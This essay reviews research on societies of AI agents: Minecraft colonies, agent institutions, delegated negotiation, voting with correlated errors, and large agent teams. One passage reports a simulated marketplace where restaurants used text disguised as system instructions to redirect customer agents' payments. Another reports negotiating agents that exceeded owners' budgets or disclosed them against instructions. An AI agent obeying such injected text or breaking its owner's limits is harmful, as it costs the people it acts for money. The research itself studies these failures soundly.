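Agents with more freedom have also reproduced human institutions in detail. In an earlier experiment by the start-up Altera, up to 1,000 agents in the building game Minecraft took jobs, voted on tax reforms and spread a religion. OODA Loop's *These AI Minecraft characters did weirdly human stuff all on their own* reports that they did this after a nudge through their prompts.

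A newer experiment, Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), gave the agents less direction. The start-up investor's research group and the company Olam Labs put 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol into one Minecraft world for three hours and gave them one goal, to build a thriving civilisation. The agents had a directory of members, shared files and private messages. They sent about 5,900 messages, or about one per agent every minute and a half.

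Within 90 seconds the agents had cut down almost every tree near the starting point. No one had appointed an agent called Ada as leader, but the others began asking her for approval simply because she was listed first in the directory.

Monsters killed agents 22 times on the first night, accounting for most of the run's 34 deaths, and the survivors became cautious. Food ran short, and an agent named Ines kept a ledger of who needed it. About an hour in, she formally approved one cooked fish for a hungry agent, on condition that it eat the fish and confirm the result. The colony also had permits, written rules and appointed operators. After the third night, another agent, Ada, told everyone to stop optional building and distant scouting and to "Idle in lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks".

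Four agents in Minecraft spent 11 minutes appointing one dedicated fertiliser operator for a small amount of bone meal and a single plot of wheat, according to the Taiwanese news report *研究揭AI代理群Minecraft困境* (林, 2026). The researchers call this a coordination trap, in which each agent reasons well but the group keeps refining the division of labour and gets little work done. The headline of *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* (Tyson, 2026) attributes the colony's failure to "paralyzing bureaucracy".

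There is better evidence that agents came up with these rules themselves than there is for the rules in the delegation game, since the stated goal mentioned neither rations nor permits, though the word "civilisation" may have suggested some kind of government. The rules also lasted, with agents applying for food and Ada's memo requiring proof that the recipient had eaten. But this was one run without a comparison, so we can't tell whether the bureaucracy caused the hunger or resulted from it. With fifty agents to feed and a deadly first night, any colony would have been under strain. Rerunning the same world without the shared files, or with a limit on messages, would help to separate these explanations.

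Most tellingly, the colony organised itself around avoiding death, even though an agent that died came back to life and lost only what it was carrying. In standard Minecraft, a player who dies returns with full health and a full food bar. Unless the researchers had changed that setting, a starving agent could have stored its belongings in a chest and let a zombie kill it to restore its food bar. The agents instead ran a ration office, which makes sense for people because they can't come back to life.

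The model seems to influence which human form of organisation the agents adopt. 林 reports that in other games, teams of GPT-6.1 Sol agents behaved like a hive, while teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents combined a single leader with democratic decisions. The GPT team won six of seven matches in Mindustry, a strategy game. That could be because of its organisation or because its individual agents played better.

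### Institutions that people could not use

The ration office shows what agents may miss if they copy people too closely. *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, a position paper by Gurney and Fred Morstatter (2026), argues that auctions, markets and contracts are only a sample of the possible institutions. All of them developed among people. Human institutions assume that a participant cannot copy a skill to somebody else in a second, exist for a single task or make all memories open to inspection.

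A service contract, for example, links the party who has the skill, the one who owes the work, the one who does it and the one who gets paid. It often makes sense for one person to fill all four roles, but with agents, each could belong to a different party. Gurney also points to the economist Narayana Kocherlakota's result that a sufficiently complete memory can replace money, because people wouldn't need it if everyone could check who had done what for whom. Whether a society needs an institution may thus depend on what its members can remember.

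The paper's main example is copying. Suppose an agent that plans delivery routes makes an exact copy of its planning skill. The copy could have any of three legal positions:

- **An independent supplier.** The copy owns its skill, owes the work it takes on and keeps the payment.
- **Licensed capacity.** The original owns the skill and receives the payment. A temporary agent without an account does the work and then disappears.
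- **A successor.** The copy owns its skill and inherits the original's commitments, but not its money. All successors of the same original share one duty for each task, whoever completes the task gets paid, and the others are then free of the duty.

Gurney simulated all three with 16 original planners, 16 copies, eight customers and 64 tasks. The routes, completion times and success rates were identical, and only the institutional facts differed. The simulations with independent suppliers and with successors each ended with 40 economic participants, while the licensing version had 24, plus 64 temporary agents that never owned anything.

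The differences would matter when something goes wrong. If a route failed, an independent supplier would be solely responsible, while a successor's relatives would still owe the customer a delivery. A temporary agent with no account could hardly pay compensation, so a licensing system would need some other way to cover losses. But every task in the simulation succeeded, so none of these situations arose. Gurney says the simulation shows that these institutions can run, but not whether they are efficient or give agents good incentives.

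The shared duty among successors has the best claim to be a new form of institution. Gurney found no complete human equivalent in a limited search, although companies that split up also pass on obligations. But researchers designed this duty, not agents. The *SCARCE* agents did make their own rules, but people would recognise them at once. No case so far shows agents creating a new form of institution themselves.

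Agents may repeat human institutions because nobody has given them the opportunity to create new ones. In the *SCARCE* experiment, agents could not copy themselves, merge or open their memories to one another, so they had little reason to look beyond human institutions. Researchers could add these abilities and see whether agents develop different rules. Gurney acknowledges that a careful search might keep leading back to familiar institutions, which would suggest that markets and contracts are not suited only to beings with human limitations.

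### Writing the constitution first

Other researchers design institutions for agents instead of waiting to see what agents create. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a constitution for agents that belong to different owners. People write the basic rules, which no agent can change. Within those rules, agents debate and pass their own laws as smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain that run exactly as written. Ordinary software then carries out the work, and people judge disputes. Every agent has a responsible owner, who bears the penalties and receives the rewards.

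The agents' freedom is therefore limited. They can set budgets, deadlines and quality standards for a task, but people decide how reputations change and how many votes a law needs. Agents with fixed roles, such as a registrar and a speaker, help run the legislature but cannot vote. So people design the constitution, and agents make some of the rules within it. Ruan and Zhang expect the whole society to stay in line with human interests if most owners are reasonable and keep their own agents in line. They set out a pre-registered experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents to test this.

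In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) argues for acting before social patterns among agents become fixed. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue goals, hold its members together and pass on its values. Ruan divided these four functions into 64 smaller ones and found at most 19% of them in the systems around OpenClaw and Moltbook.

That figure shows how far agent societies differ from a theory of human ones, but it doesn't show whether they need the missing 81%. If Gurney is right, some functions on the list may exist only because of human limitations. Ruan also has an interest in whether agent societies need such institutions. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes a plan by the NetX Foundation, where Ruan works, to provide them on its own blockchain with its own token.

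Still, the case for a constitution holds without Parsons or blockchains. The centres in the delegation game exploited their members because the rules allowed it, and a cap on what they could take would have stopped them at once. Software can also enforce rules on agents that wouldn't otherwise cooperate.

*SCARCE* shows a limit of such rules. Its designers also set the principle that price should decide, but the agents used private messages to trade favours, form alliances and establish precedents. A smart contract can block a forbidden payment, but it cannot stop two agents from promising each other their votes. Anyone who writes a constitution for agents would have to test it with agents that have memories and can talk in private.

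There is also some reason to let agents write more of their own rules. Ruan and Zhang cite experiments by the political economist Elinor Ostrom and others, in which people obeyed rules more when they had made them than when the same rules were imposed on them. Researchers could repeat this with agents by letting one group write rules for a shared resource, giving the same rules to a second group, and giving a third group none. If the rules worked equally well in the second group, a good constitution could be copied from one society of agents to another.

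## What happens when agents deal on behalf of people?

The agents that bid for computing time and those that rationed fish had no owners, so nobody outside the experiments was worse off when they bargained badly. A paired agent spends its owner's money and makes promises that its owner has to keep. It also brings private knowledge into the society, such as the most its owner would pay, and the other members can hold its owner responsible if it breaks a deal.

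Pairing also adds a new way to fail, because the agent may not do what its owner wants. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of markets with AI agents by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, traces such failures to owners who can't fully say what they want and agents that misinterpret what they do say. A house seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer also cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and much else, so the buyer's agent has the harder job. An agent may also understand its owner and still neglect the instructions, for instance by taking the first tolerable offer.

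### One desk, two agents

Suppose Dana is selling a desk and would accept €60 or more, while Emil would pay up to €100. Each agent knows only its own owner's limit. Any price between the two limits leaves both people better off. At a price of $p$, Dana gains $p - 60$ and Emil gains $100 - p$. Their gains always add up to €40, which economists call the surplus.

| What happens | Price | Dana gains | Emil gains | Total |
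|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents are equally good | €80 | €20 | €20 | €40 |
| Dana's agent negotiates better | €92 | €32 | €8 | €40 |
| Both agents hold out for too long | no sale | €0 | €0 | €0 |

The better negotiator moves €12 from Emil to Dana without creating any value. Emil still pays €8 less than his limit, so he may be happy with the deal. He would have to know Dana's limit, or what another agent would have achieved, to see what he lost. Agents do create value if they find a buyer Dana would never have met or prevent a sale from falling through.

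### How much does a stronger agent gain?

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had buyers' and sellers' agents negotiate over real cars, electronic devices and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knew the budget. Nine models played both roles against one another, with up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

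When both sides ran on DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the test, the buyer got an average discount of 6%. Weaker buyers facing R1 paid 1–2% more than R1 had paid. Weaker sellers facing R1 received 7–14% less, so a weak agent hurt sellers much more than buyers. These percentages refer to the price, and the damage to profit is greater. If a product costs the seller 80% of its price, a price cut of 14% removes 70% of the profit. (The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the houses dominate these figures.)

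Some agents also broke their owners' limits. Qwen2.5-7B went over the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%. Several models revealed their budget when the seller asked, although they had been instructed not to unless necessary, and then paid more than the retail price. Agents also bargained less hard when the budget was generous, getting discounts nearly nine percentage points smaller than under the budget that produced the largest ones. These models are all old now, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes, though two good agents can still be unequal.

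Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what style. Each employee's answers became the instructions for their agent, which had $100 to spend. On the company's chat system, a program called on agents at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The employees couldn't step in or approve anything.

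Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees did not know that the model varied. The deals were real in one of the Opus-only runs. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to swap the goods. One employee's agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

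| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.1% |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 3.0% |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 1.5% |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 37.8% |

The price differences were about a fifth of the median item price of $12. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that the agents chose their own deals, so part of Opus's advantage may come from spotting better opportunities, but an owner with a weaker agent is poorer either way.

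Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for more to begin with.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is balanced, while people with Opus gave 4.05. Anthropic also showed everyone their results from all four runs and asked them to rank the runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. The ranking is weaker evidence for Anthropic's conclusion than the ratings are, because with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for a statistically significant result. Some may well have sensed a difference, but it was far from obvious even to people who could see the outcomes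 side by side, and in an ordinary market they would see only one.

### Shopping among 300 restaurants

Colleagues trading in an office have little reason to deceive one another. Businesses competing for strangers' money do, and Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents each look for a meal among 300 restaurants, which have agents of their own. A customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as parking. The agent searches, asks restaurants questions, receives offers and pays. The customer's benefit is

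$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $P$ is the price, $V$ is what the order is worth to the customer (set at twice its average price), and $F$ is 1 if the restaurant meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If an order normally costs $12, it is worth $24. Paying $11 at a suitable restaurant yields a benefit of $13, whereas paying $9 at one without parking yields a loss of $9. An agent that looks only at prices can therefore do real harm.

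When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for all customers. With an ordinary keyword search they did worse, but still better than simply buying from the cheapest restaurant that had the right dishes. Lengthening the list from three results to a hundred reduced the customers' total benefit by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few restaurants, so a long list mainly gave them more chances to contact the wrong ones.

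Agents also accepted the first offer they received in 60–100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though for GPT-4.1 it was as low as 4.5-fold in one test. Taking the first offer does the owner no harm if later ones are no better. But once businesses learn that agents do this, they have more to gain from replying quickly than from offering better food or lower prices.

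The researchers also let restaurants cheat with invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text disguised as system instructions. How well customers were protected depended heavily on which model their agent ran on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but with GPT-4o and two small open models, the disguised instructions often redirected every payment to the cheating restaurant.

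### Bargains that people now forgo

The hopeful case for agents like these goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI is sharply reducing the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, gives the fullest version of the argument in the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*.

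Krier gives the example of routing a diesel truck down a street where a child has asthma. Suppose the short cut saves the delivery company €6 and each of 20 households would accept the fumes for 20 cents, or €4 in total. A fee of 25 cents per household would leave both sides better off, by €2 altogether. Nobody negotiates this today, because contacting 20 households would cost far more than €2. If agents could negotiate for a cent per household, the deal would be worth making. A household with a very sick child could ask for much more, and the truck would then take the long way round.

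Even when bargaining is easy, who pays whom depends on who holds the rights at the start. In the example, the households have a right to clean air and sell it. If the truck had the right to drive through instead, the households would have to offer more than €6 to stop it, which is more than clean air is worth to them. The truck would still drive through, but the households would get nothing. Krier accepts this, and also that a poor household may sell its rights cheaply because it needs the money. He would let existing law and democratic politics decide the starting rights.

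Holdouts are a harder problem. If a developer needs the consent of a hundred homeowners, any one of them can demand an absurd price. Krier suggests that owners privately enter the least they would accept, and that software turns these figures into one joint offer with the same payout for everyone. He argues that owners then do best by being honest, since exaggerating only risks losing the deal. But this holds only if no owner can raise the payout by entering a higher figure. If the software sets the payout at the highest minimum anyone enters, the owner with that minimum gains by exaggerating a little. Krier also suggests regularly taxing owners on the value they claim, which deals with this better because a high claim then costs them money.

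Another objection to the hopeful case is congestion. Shahidi and colleagues point to job applications, where writing a tailored cover letter with AI takes almost no effort, so employers receive far more of them and find it harder to pick the right person. A reader of Krier's essay similarly argued that having to spend effort or money can be useful because it shows that somebody really wants something. Platforms could charge a small fee per message to restore that signal, but this would bring back some of the friction that agents were supposed to remove.

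Another reply is that the agents will be unequal. Krier expects good agents to become cheap, as phones did (a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's), and proposes public vouchers for people who can't afford one. The comparison with phones is not quite right, because the result of a bargain depends on how the two agents compare, while a phone call doesn't get worse when the other person has a better phone. Shahidi and colleagues add that if more computing buys a better result, the price of an agent could rise with the stakes, although they expect the gains from extra computing to level off.

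However, a stronger agent doesn't always win at the other side's expense. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu et al. (2026) let people in multi-party negotiations use an AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acts for them. In the games with a delegate, people who used it gained 0.201 on average, while those who negotiated without help gained 0.218. The delegate seems to have proposed trades good for the whole group. This creates a social dilemma, since everyone would like the others to use one.

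The surplus may also end up with platforms. Shahidi and colleagues contrast agents that users bring along with "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends out as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent is convenient and has better access to data, but it may steer users towards whatever earns the platform most. Platforms could also lock other agents out. Krier trusts competition to solve this, because users would abandon an agent that served somebody else. But users would first have to notice, and in Anthropic's trial the people who got worse deals apparently found that hard. Independent tests that compare agents on the same purchases would probably help users more than their own impressions do.

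### Delegates in collective decisions

A vote binds even the people who lose it, unlike a bargain, which needs the consent of everyone who takes part. An agent that misrepresents its owner in a vote can therefore affect people who never delegated anything. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where this kind of delegation already happens. The platform creates a lasting agent for each person, starting from that person's views, and the agent deliberates with other people's agents when its owner is absent.

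Some evidence suggests that agents can represent people tolerably well. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) reports that in earlier work by Gudiño and colleagues, agents predicted a person's policy choices more accurately than the person's political orientation did. Political orientation is a weak benchmark, though, because many people disagree with their own side on particular policies.

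Even a perfectly faithful agent can only represent what its owner tells it. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models how group members choose what to reveal to their agents when there is no correct answer. Members might exaggerate to pull the decision towards what they want. For example, say three people who share an office want it at 19, 20 and 24 degrees. If their agents settle on the average, the result is 21. The third person can get 24 by telling the agent "33", provided the other two stay honest. If the agents choose the middle value instead, the result is 20 with or without the exaggeration. So the rule for combining views affects how honest people will be with their agents.

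People could also hand their votes to whichever agent seems most competent. This resembles liquid democracy, in which voters may pass their votes to someone they trust, who can pass them on again. Delegating can make the group less accurate even if the delegate is more accurate than each voter. Nine voters who are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, reach the right majority decision 73% of the time. If they all defer to one expert who is right 70% of the time, the group's accuracy drops to 70%. With 101 voters, it falls from about 98% to 70%.

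*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reviews the research on this trade-off. Kahng and colleagues proved that no rule based only on local information can guarantee both that delegation sometimes helps and that it never does serious harm. Later work found that harm is unlikely under more realistic assumptions about who delegates to whom. But in two experiments, people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted and did worse than with simple majority voting. Those voters delegated to other people, and popular AI agents could concentrate votes much further, especially if many run on one model.

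The effects of delegation on minorities and on selfishness seem to depend on how it is arranged. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews both favourable and unfavourable findings. AI delegates can satisfy minorities more often and spread influence more evenly, probably because an agent can attend every meeting and explain how much an issue matters to its owner. If four neighbours mildly prefer the courtyard lights on until midnight and a fifth can't sleep with them on, the fifth would lose a majority vote. Agents that know how strongly each person feels could agree to turn them off at ten.

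People bargain more fairly when they program an agent in advance than when they bargain themselves, yet other studies find that delegation encourages selfishness and cheating. The difference may come from how people instruct their agents. Somebody who has to write a rule such as "accept any offer above 40%" must think about what is fair before knowing which side will benefit, while somebody who only writes "get me as much as possible" can profit from the agent's lies without lying themselves. Researchers could test this explanation by randomly assigning people to give one kind of instruction or the other. Rules also matter in groups with a leader. In the game by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the rules allowed leaders to exploit the agents that had joined them.

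### How many agents should a network contain?

Agents will also mix with people who act for themselves. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (*PNAS*, March 2026), Fu, Chen and Christakis asked how many agents it takes to make the people in a network more cooperative. In their model, everyone has $k$ neighbours. A cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give a neighbour a benefit $b$, and a defector gives nothing. People occasionally copy a human neighbour, more often one who is doing well. The agents occupy random positions in the network and never change their behaviour. Neutral agents neither give nor take anything, while tit-for-tat agents reward cooperators and give defectors nothing.

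If $b$ is less than $k$ times $c$, the network alone cannot sustain cooperation, and tit-for-tat agents tip the balance only if their share exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{k(c/b) - 1}{k - 1}$$

With four neighbours and a benefit of 3.5 times the cost, the required share is about 5%, compared with about 17% for neutral agents. In simulations of 800-node networks with these values, cooperation was highest when agents made up 40–50% of the network. The paper's approximate formula gives long-run cooperation of 42% without agents, about 56% with the best share of neutral agents, and roughly 75% with the best share of tit-for-tat agents.

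More agents help at first because they separate cooperators from the defectors who would exploit them. But cooperation spreads among people only by imitation, which requires a choice of people to imitate. A person with only one human neighbour will copy that neighbour whether or not cooperation pays. In the formula, the force of selection is proportional to the average of $1 - 1/m$, where $m$ is the number of human neighbours, and $1 - 1/m$ is zero when $m$ is 1. If agents fill 90% of the network, about two thirds of the people have no human neighbour. Cooperators then cannot form clusters, and the level of cooperation drifts back towards 50%, as if people chose at random.

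The 40–50% figure is not a target for real societies, because the people in this model are simulated and, in the main version, never imitate an agent. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small fraction of bots behaving randomly was enough to improve coordination among real people. The model's agents also serve the public good by design, whereas a paired agent serves its owner and would play tit-for-tat only if that benefited the owner. Fu and colleagues do find that an intermediate share of agents works best in other games and with agents that run on language models, so the general lesson that agents can crowd out human influence seems more reliable than the exact figure.

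### Who checks the agent?

Delegating to an agent saves its owner time, but checking everything the agent did takes up most of the time saved. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that choices that make sense for each person can add up to a bad result for everyone.

Suppose ten colleagues each use an agent to write a report that all ten rely on. Checking a report takes its sender two hours. An unchecked report wastes half an hour, on average, for each of the ten, including the sender. Someone who skips the check therefore saves two hours and loses half an hour, a gain of 1.5 hours whatever the others do. But if all ten skip it, each saves two hours and loses five, so they are all worse off than if everyone had checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

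Hila expects such a group to get stuck skipping the check. Once most people skip it, deadlines adjust to the faster pace, and the few who still check spend the extra time while also suffering from everyone else's errors. He thinks communication could offer a way out, as could institutions that commit people to a common standard. In the example, a manager who rechecks one report in ten would remove the temptation to skip if the penalty for being caught were equivalent to more than 15 hours of work. A second agent could do the rechecking, preferably one that runs on a different model.

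Hila's argument is theoretical, and we don't know how many people stop checking. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) proposes testing whether repeated confident advice from an AI leads people to look things up less themselves. If they searched as much as before or more, that would be evidence against the worry.

Bargaining is especially hard to check. An owner can see from the log whether the agent stayed within its budget, but not what price a better agent would have got. Anthropic could estimate this only because it ran the whole market four times, which no single owner can do. A consumer organisation could roughly estimate it by sending different agents to buy the same goods and publishing the prices they paid.

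## When does a group of agents do better than its best member?

A second agent that rechecks a report is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. A group also gains less from voting, the simplest way to combine many answers into one, when its members make the same mistakes.

### What a vote can add

Suppose $n$ agents answer a question with two possible answers. Each agent is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. If $n$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

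$$P = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With $p = 0.6$, this comes to 68% for five agents, 75% for 11 and, as for the voters who did not delegate, about 98% for 101. In a large group the share of right votes stays close to 60%, and any share above half wins. (If each agent were right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 would be wrong about 98% of the time.)

Agents' mistakes are rarely independent, though. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' success on the same question. It is 0 if one agent's mistake tells us nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always fail together. The share of right votes then varies from question to question with a variance that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives as

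$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

For $m$ independent agents, the variance would be $p(1-p)/m$. If we set the two equal and solve for $m$, we get the number of independent agents that the group is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.1, 10,000 agents count as about 10. Adding more hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed 1/ρ. Ten independent agents that are each right 60% of the time reach the right majority about 73% of the time, if a coin breaks ties, whereas 10,000 independent ones would practically never fail. (The conversion is exact for the variance but only a rough guide to the accuracy of a vote.)

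Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.1. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three different models were each right about 82% of the time, and their error correlations were between 0.53 and 0.69. A majority vote of three independent models with that accuracy would have been right about 91% of the time, but the vote of these three was right 82.9% of the time. By the formula, they are equivalent to about 1.4 independent models.

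A vote can also do worse than the best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them a model had the correct answer but the majority vote did not select it.

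Mixing different models helps less than we might hope, because their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer and between models that are individually accurate, so the problem may get worse as models improve. At least we can estimate a team's limit by testing only a few agents. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fitted a formula much like the one above to teams of two, three and five agents, and used it to predict the effective size of larger teams. For three families of open models, the predictions were off by 5–12% on average.

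### Copies of one model

When all the agents are copies of one model, their errors are correlated because the same questions are hard for all of them. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time on six of them and 30% of the time on the other four. A single copy averages 60%. A majority vote among a very large group of copies is right on the six easier questions and wrong on the four harder ones, so it also scores 60%, although its answers are more consistent.

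In general, a vote among many copies of a model gives the answer that the model gives most often. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) derives this limit and tests it with 13 fairly small open models in teams of up to 30. The theory predicted the voting results to within half a point on average. Scores were low because the agents had to answer before giving their reasons.

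| Test | One agent | Vote of five | At least one of 30 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 34.3% | 34.1% | 54.4% |
| The same with larger numbers | 18.0% | 18.7% | 28.9% |
| Competition mathematics | 29.7% | 31.3% | 47.1% |

Averaging numerical estimates did little better. On questions that call for a rough order of magnitude, the average of 30 agents was within a factor of ten of the right answer 33.4% of the time, compared with 31.6% for one agent. If a model tends to overestimate a quantity a hundredfold, the average of 30 copies will be too large too. Averaging can't remove biases of this kind, which made up about 87% of the squared error. A team of five different models outperformed its members on these estimates, probably because their biases partly cancelled out. On the questions with a single right answer, mixed teams did not beat their strongest member.

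When agents could read one another's answers and revise their own, accuracy on school mathematics rose by 26.5 points with one teammate and 26.6 points with 29. Since the number of teammates made almost no difference, most of the gain probably came from agents reconsidering the problem. Some of the gain in *Physics of Agents* may have come from the same effect.

### How a group can get past the limit

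The limit applies to votes. If somebody can check an answer, for instance by running a program's tests, the group needs only one member to be right. The psychologist Ivan Steiner called tasks like this disjunctive. With independent attempts, the probability of success is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

An agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would be of little use in a vote, but 300 such agents with a reliable checker succeed 95% of the time. In the example with ten questions, a checker would raise the group from 60% to almost 100%. However, one agent that tried 300 times would do just as well, so the group gains nothing over the equal-compute baseline.

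A group can also do better than its best member by dividing the work. If three agents each read a third of a thousand documents, they finish sooner, and each has less text to keep track of. A single agent with enough time could read all the documents, but it may overlook important information because models use long texts imperfectly.

The largest gains should come from exchanging partial results. Consider a problem that needs three ideas in sequence, where an agent has a 10% chance of finding the next idea each day. The chance that an agent working alone solves it in three days is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, and ten isolated agents have about a 1% chance between them. If the ten share every discovery each evening, the chance that at least one of them finds the next idea is 65% a day, and the chance of solving the problem in three days is about 28%. Matching that would take about 320 isolated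 agents. This calculation is valid only if the agents can recognise a good idea, since otherwise they may all follow a bad one.

An experiment at Microsoft and Berkeley came close to this calculation. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents a shared folder with a message log and a scoreboard, but no roles or leader. They compared each team's result with the best result from isolated agents on the same model.

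| Task | Best isolated result | Communicating team |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar puzzle games solved, five agents | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Packing score after three hours | 0.883 (60 agents) | 0.945 (best of 20 teams of three) |
| Smallest program that reads handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy, four agents | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |

On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, it took 33 isolated agents to match a team of five. Each team member used more tokens than an isolated agent, but the 33 agents together still used 4.9 times as many as the team. None of the 64 agents that tried the game LP85 alone solved it, while teams of five solved it 65% of the time. A single agent with five times the usual number of moves did far worse than the teams. This is good evidence against the strongest version of Naam's view, that a large group only does faster what one agent could do anyway. However, the gains were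 concentrated in a few games, since the teams solved only four of the 25.

The packing run, in which agents tried to fit irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle, shows how such a relay works. One agent noticed that its method left gaps and proposed placing each piece where it touches the most other pieces, but its program was slow and the score barely changed. A second agent reimplemented the idea from the message log, without reading the first agent's code, and made it fast enough for a thorough search. A third agent also counted contact with the walls. The final score beat the previous record of 0.894.

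Communication did not always help. Teams started more slowly than isolated agents, and five agents sharing one agent's budget of moves did worse than a single agent with the whole budget. On command-line tasks, where agents could not reliably tell which of two partial solutions was better, two communicating agents did no better than two isolated ones. Park and colleagues also told team members to choose different approaches, which isolated agents could not do, so some of the gain may come from variety rather than from the messages themselves. *AutoScientists* (2026), a separate experiment with research agents, also found worse results without any sharing, but the isolated agents ran 50 experiments and the full team ran 71.

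### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Mathematics meets these conditions unusually well. Others can build on partial results, and a computer can check a finished proof line by line. In September 2026, OpenAI used a very large group of agents to settle one of the best-known open problems in the field.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow can break down, meaning that the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its Millennium Prize Problems and stated it in four versions. Versions A and B ask for a proof that flows stay smooth, and C and D ask for a proof that they can break down.

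According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work began on 1 September, after staff heard rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. Staff set groups of agents using a new internal model to work on all the open prize problems. Agents could search a stored copy of the internet, run code and send messages within their own group. Some groups were given versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem and others C and D, so neither side had to persuade the other before starting.

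They also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can break down even when no outside force acts on it. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler result in their prompts. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, collect each group's most useful findings, which they passed on to the other groups. They also switched to a further trained version of the model during the work.

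The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It proved version C, and with it D, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Split equally among 10,000 agents, that would be 270 messages each, with about 48,000 tokens written for every message, so most of the effort went into the agents' own work.

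OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the attempted problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, including about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

#### How much credit does the group deserve?

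The case shows that a system of communicating agents, directed by people, can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. It also shows that 10,000 agents can work for days without their messages bringing the effort to a halt. But we cannot tell how much the communication contributed, because OpenAI has published no run in which the same model used the same number of tokens without exchanging messages. We also do not know what one agent could have done with a few weeks and all the pooled findings.

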